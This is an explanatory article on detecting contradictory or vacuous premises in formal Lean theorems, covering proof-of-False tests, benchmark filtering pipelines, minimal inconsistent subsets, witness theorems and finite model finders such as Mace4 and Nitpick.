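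The test must also keep every premise, and a program that replaces the text after the colon can lose some. In one ProverBench theorem, the equation x² + y² − 1 = 4xy comes after the colon, as the first half of an implication, so this edit would delete it along with the conclusion. A variable from the top of the file can also disappear if it appears only in the conclusion. Che and colleagues avoid losing variables by working on the elaborated statement, the full form Lean produces after expanding notation and filling in variables and instances.

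Some theorems need an extra hypothesis before the test can succeed. The premises about the increasing sequence are satisfiable when n = 0, so a prover can derive `False` only with the added hypothesis `0 < n`. Restricting the test to the intended cases exposes theorems whose premises can be satisfied only in unintended cases.

### When the search finds nothing

A proof is a finite text, so a program could list all possible proofs, starting with the shortest, and check each one. If one of them derives `False` from the premises, the program eventually reaches it. If none does, the program runs forever. A timeout therefore doesn't show whether such a proof exists, however long the program ran.

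A second program could run alongside and search for a finite model of the premises. It would find one whenever one exists, but some satisfiable premises have only infinite models. Suppose that < is transitive, that nothing is less than itself, and that every object has a greater one. The natural numbers satisfy these premises but no finite collection of objects does, so neither program would ever stop. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine in every case whether premises in first-order logic are contradictory. Lean's logic has the same limitation. According to *Bennett's Conjecture in Lean 4* (2026), which uses Lean to study arguments in Spinoza, users cannot even state within Lean that certain premises fail to prove a conclusion. They can construct a model instead.

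A contradiction can also exist but be very hard to derive. Suppose a theorem assumes that x, y and z are positive integers, that n > 2, and that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ. A proof of `False` from these hypotheses is a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. `omega` fails on them, but it also fails if n > 2 is replaced by n = 2, when the hypotheses are satisfiable because 3² + 4² = 5², so its failure doesn't distinguish the two cases.

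The search always ends for some restricted kinds of premises, such as linear inequalities over the integers. A complete procedure for these inequalities returns either a contradiction or values that satisfy all of them. Outside such cases, a tool should report a failed search as undecided. Che and colleagues grade such a result "inconclusive".

### Hypothesis rejection and later filters

In *DeepSeek-Prover*, Xin, Guo and colleagues (2024) made early large-scale use of the test, which they called "hypothesis rejection". To get training data for an AI prover, they collected 869,659 mathematics problems from the web and had a language model translate them into Lean. The model then graded the statements, and the researchers discarded those it rated "fair" or "poor". They also had the model try to prove each statement with its conclusion replaced by `False`, and discarded those where it succeeded.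 The two filters left 712,073 statements, but that figure does not show how many the second filter removed.

Their example of a rejected statement, slightly adapted, has a hypothesis about every complex number z.

```
example (θ : ℝ)
    (h₀ : ∀ z : ℂ, z ^ 2 = -1 ∧ z ^ 3 = -1 ∧ z ^ 6 = 1)
    (h₁ : Real.tan θ = 2 * Real.sqrt 3) : False := by
  simpa using h₀ 1
```

The term `h₀ 1` applies the hypothesis to z = 1, giving 1² = −1, which `simpa` simplifies to `False`. The original conclusion was θ = 5π/3, which conflicts with `h₁` because the tangent of 5π/3 is −√3. The statement would therefore be false without `h₀`, and it is provable only because `h₀` is contradictory.

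If a statement passed this filter, it meant only that one model with 7 billion parameters had not found a contradiction in its premises. The trained version of that model solved 46.3% of the miniF2F test problems with 64 attempts at each, so harder contradictions could easily remain. Xin and colleagues observed that at least 20% of the statements were still incorrect after filtering.

Other checks in pipelines from 2025 and 2026 catch different faults. *FormalMATH* (2025), which introduced the benchmark FormalMath, removed 1.6% of statements by proving their negations with an AI prover. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) describes the same procedure for statements that its prover had not solved. The procedure finds false statements but keeps vacuous theorems, because a vacuous theorem is true and the negation of the whole theorem therefore has no proof. FormalMath still contains the sequence problem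 whose hypothesis implies 0 = 1 at n = 0.

Other pipelines use language models to check the premises. *EvolProver* (2025) prompts a model to judge whether a problem contains logical contradictions. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of research problems in theoretical computer science, uses six AI jurors, three from each of two model families. The jurors check each statement for vacuous assumptions and other degenerate readings, and separately compare a back-translation of the Lean statement with the original problem. A statement needs at least two votes from each family on both checks, and 221 of 398 passed.

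Votes of this kind are weaker evidence than a proof of `False`, because jurors can overlook a contradiction. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two earlier models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on 92 problems with known labels. For the category of errors that includes contradictory premises, the models' F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) were only 0.18 and 0.15. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes an AI judge that approved the translation of a formula about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals. A review of the proof found that two hypotheses about these zeros contradicted each other, and the project then added a mechanical vacuity check.

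Despite its name, the "consistency check" in *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback* (2025) compares a Lean statement with the informal problem rather than testing whether the statement's premises are consistent. A faithful translation of an impossible problem, such as the one about quadratics with positive coefficients, would pass. Lee and colleagues scan for eleven suspicious patterns, including theorems whose conclusion is just `True` and existence claims that put no condition on the object. Such a scan takes little compute, but patterns like these indicate empty statements, not conflicts between two meaningful hypotheses.

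### Which prover to use

For a theorem of the form "if H then C", the vacuity checker of Ammanamanchi and colleagues tries to prove not-H, which is the same as deriving `False` from H. It uses `omega` and `simp`, two of the Lean tactics that need the least compute. `simp` simplifies expressions with known equations and equivalences. Because such checks need little compute and give the same result every time, the team could run its whole suite of checkers over 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems counting repeats. The suite produced 4,833 findings, 398 of which included a machine-checkable proof that a statement was unprovable or vacuous. The published breakdown lists 199 findings about axioms and 79 counterexamples, but does not count contradictory hypotheses separately.

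`omega` handles linear facts about integers and natural numbers, so it cannot use a hypothesis about real numbers. It also does not choose values for a hypothesis that begins with "for every", so it misses the contradiction in the periodic word example, which requires setting N' = 0. `simp` can prove that every word has period 0 when given that goal, but it does not find the value 0 itself.

Che and colleagues tried nine automatic provers, including `nlinarith` for nonlinear inequalities and `aesop` for general proof search. On a file that imports Mathlib, a typical check took 0.3 seconds, after about 13.5 seconds to load the file the first time. They checked 1,470 formalizations of textbook and graduate-level problems and 57 synthetic statements, and found 41 counterexamples and six cases of contradictory hypotheses. The team had planted three of those six cases, and the other three were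 among the 1,470 formalizations. The true number may be higher, since the provers missed one of the four planted cases.

SMT solvers are programs that check whether formulas about numbers, arrays and similar data can all be true, so they can show that premises are consistent as well as that they are inconsistent. In *Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026), language models write input for the solver Z3, which first tests the premises without any conclusion. `unsat` means the premises are inconsistent, and `sat` means they have a model, which the solver can display. Ganguly and colleagues treat `unknown`, timeouts and errors as unresolved. For a Lean theorem, someone must first translate the hypotheses and every relevant definition, and the solver's answer applies only to that translation.

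First-order provers such as Vampire and E are better at choosing instances. Given the definition of a period and the fact that x + 0 = x, such a prover can match the two and find N' = 0 on its own. In *Δ₁-LLM*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe these provers as complete in the limit, meaning they will find any first-order contradiction if they run long enough. If there is no contradiction, the search may never end. Xin and colleagues write that these tools often struggle with the complex theorems found in modern proof assistants.

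AI provers can work directly in Lean, use its library and guess a helpful instance, as one did with the periodic word. The kernel checks whatever proof they produce, so a success is as reliable as one from `omega`. Their failures are harder to interpret because no one can say in advance which contradictions a given model will miss.

| Prover | Cost | Contradictions it often misses |
|---|---|---|
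| `omega` and `simp` | usually under a second | those that need a well-chosen instance or nonlinear reasoning |
| SMT solver | translation, then anything up to the time limit | those that need induction or difficult quantifiers |
| First-order prover | translation, then anything up to the time limit | those that depend on heavy arithmetic or induction |
| AI prover | many attempts by a large model | hard to predict |

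It makes sense to run the fast tactics on every statement and save the provers that need more compute for the statements that matter. If a stronger prover fails to find a contradiction, that is better evidence that the premises are consistent, though still not conclusive.

### Proving the conclusion and its negation

A variant of the test is to keep the conclusion and try to prove both it and its negation from the same hypotheses. If both attempts succeed, the hypotheses are contradictory, as a short Lean proof shows.

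```
example (H P : Prop) (yes : H → P) (no : H → ¬P) : ¬H :=
  fun h => no h (yes h)
```

In principle, trying to prove both P and not-P from H finds exactly the same contradictions as the direct test, since a proof of `False` from H yields both. Its advantage is that many pipelines already attempt both proofs. Proving only one of them is no evidence that the hypotheses are consistent, because contradictory hypotheses would also allow that proof.

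After hypothesis rejection, Xin and colleagues ran the two searches in parallel to save time on false statements. They stopped both as soon as one succeeded, reasoning that the other could not then succeed. That holds only if the hypotheses are consistent. If a contradictory set had passed the earlier filter, the pipeline would have stored the first proof it found as training data and stopped before finding the second. Letting both searches continue on a sample of statements would reveal some of these cases but would take more time.

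*Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026), which formalizes proofs from Euclid's *Elements*, explicitly assumes that the axioms and hypotheses do not prove `False`. Its method can accept a proof or refute one of its steps, and the paper needs this assumption to show that both cannot happen, because together they would prove `False`. Ganguly and colleagues instead treat success at both proving and refuting as a sign that the premises of a translated argument conflict.

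If a theorem seems to have both a proof and a refutation, what that means depends on exactly what the refutation negates. Take the hypotheses n < 3 and 5 < n with the conclusion "n is even". The hypotheses contradict each other, so both "n is even" and "n is not even" follow from them. But the negation of the entire theorem is "there is an n with n < 3 and 5 < n that is not even", which has no proof because there is no such n. If a theorem and the negation of the entire theorem both had proofs, the axioms or the checker would be at fault, not the hypotheses. *Maestro* (2026), which describes a system of cooperating proof agents, accepts a refutation only if it negates the complete statement, with every variable and premise. It also asks the reviewing agent to note any proof that works by explosion from inconsistent axioms.

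### Locating the conflict

A proof of `False` shows that something is wrong with a theorem's premises, but there may be twenty of them to check. The usual way to narrow the search is to find a minimal inconsistent subset, which Xu and colleagues define as an unsatisfiable set that becomes satisfiable if any member is removed.

1. a ≤ b
2. b ≤ c
3. c < a
4. d > 0

The first three premises give a ≤ b ≤ c < a, so a < a. To find the subset mechanically, one removes each premise in turn and puts it back unless the remaining premises are still inconsistent.

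| Premise removed | Can the others all hold? | Action |
|---|---|---|
| a ≤ b | yes: a = 1, b = 0, c = 0, d = 1 | put it back |
| b ≤ c | yes: a = 1, b = 1, c = 0, d = 1 | put it back |
| c < a | yes: a = b = c = 0, d = 1 | put it back |
| d > 0 | no | leave it out |

The result is a ≤ b, b ≤ c and c < a, and the values in the table prove that it is minimal. With n premises, the method needs n tests. If the prover times out after a premise is removed, the method puts that premise back, even though it may be unnecessary. The final set is still inconsistent, but it may not be minimal.

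An SMT solver can often find the conflicting premises in one run. If the user names each premise, then after `unsat` the solver can list an unsat core, which is a set of premises it used to reach the contradiction. A core need not be minimal, so it is often a starting point for the removal method. Xu and colleagues mention dedicated tools for this purpose, including MUSer2 and MARCO. Removal is more complicated in Lean because one hypothesis can mention another. Che and colleagues' tool does not let a user drop a hypothesis that a later one depends on.

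A minimal subset narrows down the fault but doesn't show which premise is wrong. In the example, dropping any one of the three premises restores satisfiability, so only a comparison with the original problem can show which one the translator got wrong. In the periodic word, the subset is `hN` and `hW'`. `hN` matches the problem, so the mistake must be in `hW'`.

There can also be several minimal contradictory subsets, as with the three equations from *DeepSeek-Prover*. Because they apply to every complex number, each is contradictory by itself: z = 1 refutes z² = −1 and z³ = −1, and z = 0 refutes z⁶ = 1. If a translator notices the quantifier and makes the hypothesis about a single z, the equations still conflict. If z² = −1, then z is i or −i, so z³ is not −1. The same equation gives z⁶ = (−1)³ = −1, which contradicts z⁶ = 1. There are now two minimal subsets, both containing z² = −1. Without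 that equation, z = −1 satisfies the other two, so z² = −1 is the first thing to compare with the source. After any repair, one should run the test again in case another conflict remains.

The same idea helps in writing good problems. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) generates logic problems whose premises are consistent and each necessary for the conclusion. The premises and the negation of the conclusion together form a minimal inconsistent subset.

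### Theorems meant to end in False

Some good theorems have contradictory hypotheses on purpose. The irrationality of √2 is an example.

```
theorem sqrt_two (p q : Nat) (hq : q ≠ 0)
    (h : p ^ 2 = 2 * q ^ 2) : False := by
  sorry
```

If √2 were equal to p/q, then p² would equal 2q², and the theorem rules this out. Replacing the conclusion by `False` changes nothing here, so the test succeeds exactly when a prover can prove the theorem. The result also depends on how the theorem is written. One could drop `h` and write the conclusion as `p ^ 2 ≠ 2 * q ^ 2`, which Lean defines as "if p² = 2q², then `False`". Lean's kernel treats the two versions as the same theorem, but a test that replaces everything after the colon finds a contradiction only in the first, because the only premise left in the second is `q ≠ 0`.

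Testing an impossibility theorem requires separating the claim it is meant to refute from the hypotheses that describe the setting. In `sqrt_two`, the equation is the claim and `q ≠ 0` is the setting. The setting should be satisfiable, as it is for `q = 1`. If a translator had added the hypothesis `q < 1` by mistake, it would conflict with `q ≠ 0`. `False` would then follow without the equation, and the theorem would show nothing about √2. Every minimal contradictory subset of the hypotheses should therefore include the refuted claim, because if one leaves it out, the setting is already contradictory.

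Some proofs derive a contradiction to show that hypotheses conflict with each other. *A Proof in Coq that Core Logic is not Paraconsistent* (2026) uses the proof assistant Coq to derive `False` from two named hypotheses, without declaring any axioms. One hypothesis is a claim that the logician Neil Tennant makes about his own system, Core Logic. The other is that a particular rule for rejecting arguments applies to one case in that system. The theorem shows that the two hypotheses cannot both hold. If either were contradictory by itself, the other would not be needed to derive `False`, so a reviewer should test each one separately.

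Lemmas inside a proof by contradiction are harder to recognise, because their conclusions look ordinary. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem assumes a solution of the equation and establishes properties of an elliptic curve built from it. The hypotheses of each lemma about that curve can never all hold, so a prover with access to the finished theorem could derive `False` from them, even though the lemma is correct and the proof needs it. A test cannot distinguish these lemmas from mistranslations, so their authors need to record that the contradiction is intended.

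## Showing that the premises can all hold at once

A theorem's hypotheses may conflict even when every prover fails to derive `False` from them. One example that satisfies all the hypotheses proves that they can hold together, and Lean can check a separate theorem stating that such an example exists. If the original theorem is "for every x, if H(x) then C(x)", the separate theorem is "there is an x with H(x)", without the conclusion C.

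Here is the companion for the periodic-word problem in CombiBench, using the corrected hypothesis, which no longer counts 0 as a period.

```
example : ∃ (W : ℤ → Fin 2) (n : ℕ+) (N : ℕ),
    2 ^ n.1 < N ∧
    Function.Periodic W N ∧
    ∀ N' : ℕ, 0 < N' → N' < N → ¬ Function.Periodic W N' := by
  refine ⟨fun x => if x % 3 = 2 then 1 else 0, 1, 3, ?_, ?_, ?_⟩
  · show 2 ^ 1 < 3
    norm_num
  · intro x
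    have h : (x + 3) % 3 = x % 3 := by omega
    simp [h]
  · intro N' h0 h3 hp
    interval_cases N'
    · simpa using hp 1
    · simpa using hp 0
```

The `refine` line supplies a word W, n = 1 and N = 3 as the witness. W has the letter 1 at each position x that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3, and the letter 0 elsewhere, so it reads 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, ... Three premises remain to be proved. The first is 2 < 3. The second holds because adding 3 to x doesn't change the remainder. For the third, N' can only be 1 or 2. If 1 were a period, W(2) would equal W(1), and if 2 were a period, W(2) would equal W(0). Both are impossible because W(2) is 1, while W(0) and W(1) are 0. Under the faulty hypothesis, N' could also be 0, and the proof would fail in that case because 0 is a period of every word.

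A witness that satisfies all the hypotheses rules out any later proof that they conflict, provided Lean is consistent, because applying that proof to the witness would prove `False`.

```
example (α : Type) (H : α → Prop) (w : ∃ x, H x)
    (bad : ∀ x, H x → False) : False :=
  let ⟨x, hx⟩ := w
  bad x hx
```

The companion theorem has to include every premise, even those the original statement doesn't display. Lean enforces part of this. Nobody can construct an `Account` with balance 0, because the structure requires a proof that the balance is positive, so an attempt to write a witness for the theorem `surplus` fails at the conflicting field. Similarly, a witness for a theorem that assumes `[Group G]` must include an actual group.

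An inconsistent custom axiom such as `T10` can be used to prove any existence claim. A witness therefore shows that the premises can all hold only if running `#print axioms` on it lists nothing beyond the standard axioms.

The witness is worth keeping in the file next to the theorem, because it stops compiling if a library change makes the hypotheses contradictory. Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that definitions change between versions of Mathlib, which can change the meaning of benchmark statements.

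### Finite model search

Writing a witness by hand requires some knowledge of the subject. A program can search for one without that knowledge if it looks only at finite models. It fixes the number of elements, turns the premises into statements about those elements, and passes them to a SAT solver, which decides whether statements built from "and", "or" and "not" can all be true at once. If they can't, the program adds an element and tries again.

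Suppose we have two premises about a relation R: no element is related to itself, and every element is related to some element. If 0 is the only element, the premises become "not R(0,0)" and "R(0,0)", which conflict. If the elements are 0 and 1, there are four basic statements, R(0,0), R(0,1), R(1,0) and R(1,1), each true or false. The premises then become the following list.

1. not R(0,0)
2. not R(1,1)
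3. R(0,0) or R(0,1)
4. R(1,0) or R(1,1)

Lines 1 and 3 force R(0,1) to be true, and lines 2 and 4 force R(1,0) to be true. All four lines then hold, so the model has two elements, each related to the other. Functions work similarly. Each pair of elements a and b has a basic statement "f(a) = b", and extra lines require exactly one value b for each a.

The number of candidates grows quickly. A set of n elements has n² ordered pairs, each of which can be related or not, so it has 2^(n²) binary relations.

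| Elements | Binary relations | Different up to renaming |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 10 |
| 3 | 512 | 104 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 3,044 |
| 5 | 33,554,432 | 291,968 |

With ten elements there are 2^100 relations, about 10^30. A table for a binary operation such as multiplication has n choices for each of its n² cells, so four elements allow more than 4 billion tables. The list of statements also grows, but more slowly. Transitivity involves three elements at a time, so it produces n³ lines, or 1,000 for ten elements. Solvers can handle searches of this size without checking every candidate because, as in the small example, each line that forces a value removes a large share of them.

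Much of the remaining work is repetition, because renaming a model's elements, for example by swapping 0 and 1 throughout, gives another model with the same structure. There are n! ways to rename n elements, so if one arrangement of ten elements fails, up to 3,628,799 renamed copies of it fail as well. Symmetry breaking adds rules that exclude most of these copies in advance. A common rule for constants is that a new constant may take only a value already in use or the smallest unused one. For example, three constants a, b and c can be assigned values from a five-element domain in 125 ways. Under the rule, a must be 0, b must be 0 or 1, and c can be at most one more than the largest value so far, which leaves five assignments. These correspond to the five ways in which three constants can coincide or differ, so every model still has a renamed copy that satisfies the rule.

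### Mace4 and Prover9

Prover9 and Mace4 are companion programs for first-order logic. Prover9 searches for proofs and Mace4 for finite models. Mace4 accepts most Prover9 input files, according to the Prover9 manual (2008), so a user can write the premises once and run both programs.

```
formulas(assumptions).
  m != n.
  m = n.
  m = n -> p.
end_of_list.

formulas(goals).
  -p.
end_of_list.
```

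Prover9 proves the goal `-p`, which means "not p", and it also proves `p` if that is the goal instead. Mace4 finds no model of the three assumptions at any size. Without `m != n`, it easily finds one in which m and n are both 0 and p is true.

Testing the assumptions alone requires removing the goal from the file. If the file includes a goal, Mace4 looks for a counterexample, a model in which the assumptions are true and the goal is false. A correct theorem has no counterexample whether or not its assumptions are consistent, so with the goal included, the search would find nothing for either a sound theorem or a vacuous one.

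A later manual for Prover9 (2009) describes Mace4's search. A model has one domain, whose members are always the numbers from 0 to n − 1, and Mace4 represents functions and relations as tables over it. Premises about both points and lines therefore need a predicate to tell them apart. By default the search starts with two elements and enlarges the domain until it finds a model or reaches a limit. If the premises imply that any two elements are equal, their only models have one element, and the default search misses them. Mace4 can print the values it deduces before it starts guessing, which often helps to explain why there is no model of a given size. The program is old, but the Linux distribution Debian still packages it.

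A user who publishes Prover9 proofs can include a Mace4 model of the assumptions with each one. Readers can then check that the assumptions are consistent by evaluating them in a small table, without trusting the search that produced it.

### Nitpick

Isabelle, another proof assistant, comes with Nitpick, a model finder for higher-order logic, which can make statements about all functions or sets as well as all individual objects. *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (2019) explains that a library called Kodkod reduces the problem to a propositional one, and a SAT solver then searches for a model that falsifies the conjecture while satisfying the relevant axioms and definitions.

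Infinite types such as the natural numbers don't fit into a finite table, so Nitpick works with fragments of them. It might keep only 0 to 4 and treat 4 + 1 as unknown. A premise then counts as true only if the unknown values cannot make it false, because a model of the fragment is useful only if it extends to the whole type.

Nitpick normally looks for countermodels, so one way to test premises is to give it a lemma with those premises and the conclusion `False`. Since `False` is false in every model, any countermodel to the lemma is a model of the premises. The altered statement from hypothesis rejection can thus be given to a prover and a model finder at the same time. Nitpick's `satisfy` option makes it search for a model directly. *A Formalisation of Abstract Argumentation in Higher-Order Logic* (2021) uses this option to list all the acceptable ways to resolve a set of arguments that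 attack one another.

Model finders can give detailed output. *Modelling Value-oriented Legal Reasoning in LogiKEy* (2020), which formalizes a theory of legal reasoning, prints a model with one individual and three possible worlds, and the model shows which party the predicate for capturing something applies to in each world. The paper credits good response times to Isabelle's ability to search for proofs, models and countermodels in parallel. *Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL* (2023) reports timings for a logic of conditional obligation on a laptop chip with 8 GB of memory. Nitpick took 15 seconds to find 40 models and countermodels, and Sledgehammer, Isabelle's link to automatic provers, took 95 seconds to establish 34 formulas and six implications between properties. The paper found Nitpick's answers more informative because Nitpick gave the whole model, while Sledgehammer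 listed the facts needed for a proof but not the derivation.

Nitpick's models were always correct in that study, but the program has had bugs. Denis Lohner reported one to its developers that a student had found. Nitpick gave a counterexample, labelled "genuine", to the lemma that taking infinitely many elements from a list returns the whole list, even though the lemma has a one-line proof. Jasmin Blanchette, who developed the tool, replied that the counterexample showed Nitpick was unsound. It is therefore best to treat a model from any search program as a suggestion until a proof checker has confirmed that it satisfies the premises. For a small finite table, the checker can confirm this case by case.

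### Why Lean is harder

Lean went without a comparable tool for years. In *Model finding/Automatic counter example generation in Lean*, Bayer (2024) asked whether anyone was working on one. Bayer had found Nitpick useful in Isabelle for checking definitions as well as for finding wrong theorems. After defining a graph, for example, a user can ask Nitpick for one with a given number of vertices, and if it finds none, the definition may contain a mistake. Henrik Böving knew of no such tool for Lean. Jannis Limperg said this was because building one would take a lot of work and bring little academic reward.

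The work is large partly because of dependent types, which depend on values. Nitpick chooses a size for each basic type before it fills in the functions and relations, but in Lean the size of `Fin n` is n, which may be one of the values the search has to find. A structure can also have a proof as a field, as `Account` does, so a candidate object isn't complete until the search produces that proof or the translation replaces it with an ordinary condition. Even a group is such an object, since it combines an operation with proofs of its laws.

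Lean types can also be empty, whereas Isabelle's cannot, and this affects what the result means. The premises "no element is related to itself" and "every element is related to some element" both hold in an empty type, but nobody would accept that as a model of them. A Coq user raised the question of empty types in nunchaku-inria's *Issues*, the issue list for the model finder Nunchaku.

Simon Cruanes and Jasmin Blanchette designed Nunchaku as a successor to Nitpick that several proof assistants could share. According to *Extending Nunchaku to Dependent Type Theory* (2016), Nitpick poses a series of finite problems of increasing size, whereas Nunchaku translates its input once and passes it to an SMT solver that chooses the sizes. The solver also chooses a finite part of the domain for each recursive function. The models it finds are classical (every statement is either true or false), and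 two functions with the same values are equal in them. Without extra axioms, Coq and Lean have other models too, but according to the paper, the restriction probably doesn't matter much in practice. It matters even less for ordinary Lean mathematics, which uses the classical axioms anyway.

In *Meta-programming with the Lean proof assistant*, Le Hénaff (2018) built a link between Nunchaku and Lean 3, the previous version of Lean. To find a natural number n with n² = 16, for example, the link first collects the six definitions that this statement needs, including those of the natural numbers, addition, multiplication and powers. It then translates them for Nunchaku, runs the search and translates any answer back. The prototype failed on dependent types that were not propositions, so it could not handle structures such as groups. Its design also left out quotient types, in which related elements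 count as equal.

Nunchaku is harder to rely on than Mace4 or Nitpick. The version in OCaml's *package nunchaku* (2018) is 0.6, from October 2018. In November 2022 a user reported many compilation errors and a release page that would not load. Nunchaku-inria's project page lists an Isabelle interface and marks the Coq plugin as not working. Development continued after 2018, however, and nunchaku-inria's documentation includes the newer solver cvc5 among those the program can use.

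Ammanamanchi and colleagues single out Chako, which connects current Lean to the model finder Nunchaku, as recent progress. They add that detecting many of the defects they found in benchmarks requires a judgement about meaning that model finders cannot yet make. For example, a model finder could have shown that the corrected periodic-word premises are satisfiable, but not that they describe the word in the original problem.

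Two other tools cover particular kinds of premises. Lean (2025) introduced `grind`, a general-purpose tactic whose solver for linear integer arithmetic can construct models. Soulat (2025), in *Building an SMT backend for Lean4*, announced Lean-blaster, which a team working on smart contracts built partly to give programmers counterexamples. In the discussion that Bayer started, Böving explained that the values `omega` suggests may violate a hypothesis that the solver ignored because it couldn't process it. This limitation applies to this sort of tool in general. Users can check the values by putting them into a witness theorem and running it through the kernel.

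### Premises with only infinite models

A search through finite models cannot show that premises like the earlier three about < can all hold at once. Those premises are that < is transitive, that nothing is less than itself, and that every element has a greater one. The natural numbers satisfy all three, but no finite non-empty collection does.

Given any element x₀, some x₁ is greater than it, some x₂ is greater than x₁, and so on. If there are only n elements, the list x₀, x₁, ..., xₙ has n + 1 entries, so some element occurs twice, say as xᵢ and later as xⱼ. Then xᵢ < xⱼ by transitivity, which is impossible because xᵢ and xⱼ are the same element and nothing is less than itself.

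Mace4 would report that there is no model with two elements, then none with three, and so on up to its limit. Each report is correct, but together they may look like evidence of a contradiction. Nitpick's fragments don't solve the problem either, because a fragment such as 0 to 4 contains no number greater than 4, so Nitpick cannot confirm that every number has a greater one.

The infinite model takes a few lines of Lean. The premises are the fields of a type class, and an instance of the class is a model.

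```
class Endless (A : Type) where
  start : A
  lt : A → A → Prop
  irrefl : ∀ x, ¬ lt x x
  trans : ∀ x y z, lt x y → lt y z → lt x z
  next : ∀ x, ∃ y, lt x y

instance : Endless Nat where
  start := 0
  lt := fun x y => x < y
  irrefl := Nat.lt_irrefl
  trans := fun _ _ _ => Nat.lt_trans
  next := fun x => ⟨x + 1, Nat.lt_add_one x⟩
```

The field `start` is there only to exclude the empty type. For each of the other fields, the instance gives a definition or a proof about the natural numbers, and the kernel checks them all.

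*Bennett's Conjecture in Lean 4* treats Spinoza's axioms in this way, as fields of a class over an arbitrary type of "things", so they hold only where someone assumes or constructs an instance. If the paper had declared them with the keyword `axiom`, any conflict among them would have made the whole environment inconsistent, and a model built there would not have shown that the axioms can all hold at once. The paper then adds stronger principles in layers, as classes that extend the basic one. Each layer needs its own check, because a model of the basic axioms may not satisfy the added principle.

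When the natural numbers or another familiar structure won't work as a model, someone has to invent an infinite one, and programs can now do some of this. *Trace-Tree Magmas* (2026) searches for infinite sets with one binary operation, called magmas, that satisfy one equation and violate another. An operation on an infinite set can't be written out as a complete table, so the search describes it by rules. A proof must then show that the rules never give two results for the same pair of inputs, that the set is infinite, that the first equation holds for all elements, and that the second fails somewhere. A fast internal checker discards bad candidates, and every reported model must pass a final check in Lean. Such a model shows that the first equation and the negation of the second are satisfiable together, even if no finite model satisfies both.

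### What no program can do

No program can recognise every satisfiable set of first-order premises, however much time it has, so the gap left by infinite models cannot be fully closed. If a method eventually recognised every such set, one could run it alongside a search for a contradiction. One of the two would always finish, so together they would decide whether any given premises conflict, which Church and Turing proved impossible.

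Even when the question is restricted to finite models, no program can determine in every case whether the premises have one, as Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. So there is no general method for computing, from the premises, a size beyond which the search needn't go. If there were, a program could try every size up to that limit and answer "no" if it found no model.

Such a limit does exist for some restricted premises. Suppose the premises contain constants but no functions, and every quantifier is a "for all" at the front. One can then remove from any model the elements that no constant names, and every "for all" statement that was true still holds. If there are k constants, with k at least 1, it is therefore enough to search for models with up to k elements. The contradictory Mace4 file has two constants and no quantifiers, so finding no model with one or two elements proves that its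 assumptions are inconsistent. The search therefore has to be set to start at size 1 instead of the default. The premise that every element has a greater one is outside this class because its "some" comes after a "for all".

The witness for the periodic word shows only that its premises are consistent if Lean's own axioms are. Lean cannot remove that condition by itself, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. Any proof that Lean is consistent must therefore assume something that Lean cannot prove. The proof for the con-leche kernel, for example, assumes a consistent set theory.

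One can still prove relative consistency, meaning that a doubtful theory is consistent if a trusted one is. The usual method is interpretation, which consists of translating each basic notion of the doubtful theory into the trusted one and proving each translated axiom there. Any derivation of a contradiction in the doubtful theory would then translate, line by line, into one in the trusted theory.

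The classic example comes from nineteenth-century geometry. In hyperbolic geometry, given a line and a point not on it, more than one line passes through the point without meeting the given line. This can be interpreted in ordinary Euclidean geometry if "point" means a point inside a fixed circle and "line" means a chord of that circle. Given a chord and a point not on it, many chords pass through the point without crossing the given chord. With suitable definitions of distance and angle, the other axioms hold as well. So if hyperbolic geometry were contradictory, Euclidean geometry would be too. The instance `Endless Nat` is a smaller example of the same argument. A Lean proof that `Endless` is contradictory, applied to the natural numbers, would be a proof of `False` in Lean.

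The dependence on a trusted theory rarely matters in practice to someone assessing a theorem. Anyone who accepts the proof already relies on Lean's axioms, and a witness that uses the same axioms adds no new assumption.

### Witnesses that are too easy

A more common weakness is that the witness comes from a trivial case, like the one-term increasing sequence. Suppose a translator means to assume that xy = yx for all x and y in a group, but writes xy = x. Cancelling x gives y = 1 for every y, so the hypothesis holds only in the group with one element. That group is enough to prove the witness theorem, but the translated theorem applies to no other group.

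Model finders tend to return such witnesses because they try small domains first. As in the test for `False`, one can add a condition that excludes the trivial case, such as requiring two different elements, a positive length or a nonzero function, and search again. The condition is only for the test, and the theorem stays unchanged.

*A Formalisation of Abstract Argumentation in Higher-Order Logic* uses Nitpick to search for examples in this way. It labels each argument in a dispute as accepted, rejected or undecided. In an admissible labelling, every attacker of an accepted argument is rejected, and every rejected argument has an accepted attacker. Labelling everything undecided satisfies both conditions, so showing only that an admissible labelling exists is uninformative. The paper therefore also searches for one that accepts a particular argument, and for one that uses all three labels.

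If a theorem is meant to cover a range of values, a single witness may not be enough. The periodic-word witness has n = 1, so it does not show whether the premises can hold for n = 2 or n = 50. To cover every n, let N be 2ⁿ + 1 and let W have the letter 1 at each multiple of N and 0 everywhere else. The word repeats after N letters, and N is greater than 2ⁿ. No smaller positive number N' is a period, because the letter at position 0 is 1 and the letter at position N', which is not a multiple of N, is 0. The companion theorem can then begin with "for every n, there are W and N", which is a stronger check than the version with n = 1 and needs only a slightly longer proof.

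## Searching for counterexamples to the conclusion

A witness only has to satisfy a theorem's hypotheses, while a counterexample must also make the conclusion false. For the false statement "every whole number above 2 is odd", 3 and 4 are both witnesses for the hypothesis n > 2, but only 4 is a counterexample.

For a theorem of the form "for every x, if H(x) then C(x)", finding a counterexample means proving that some x satisfies H(x) but not C(x). This proof shows that the hypotheses can all hold together and that the theorem is false.

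```
example (α : Type) (H C : α → Prop) (ce : ∃ x, H x ∧ ¬ C x) :
    (∃ x, H x) ∧ ¬ (∀ x, H x → C x) :=
  let ⟨x, hx, hc⟩ := ce
  ⟨⟨x, hx⟩, fun all => hc (all x hx)⟩
```

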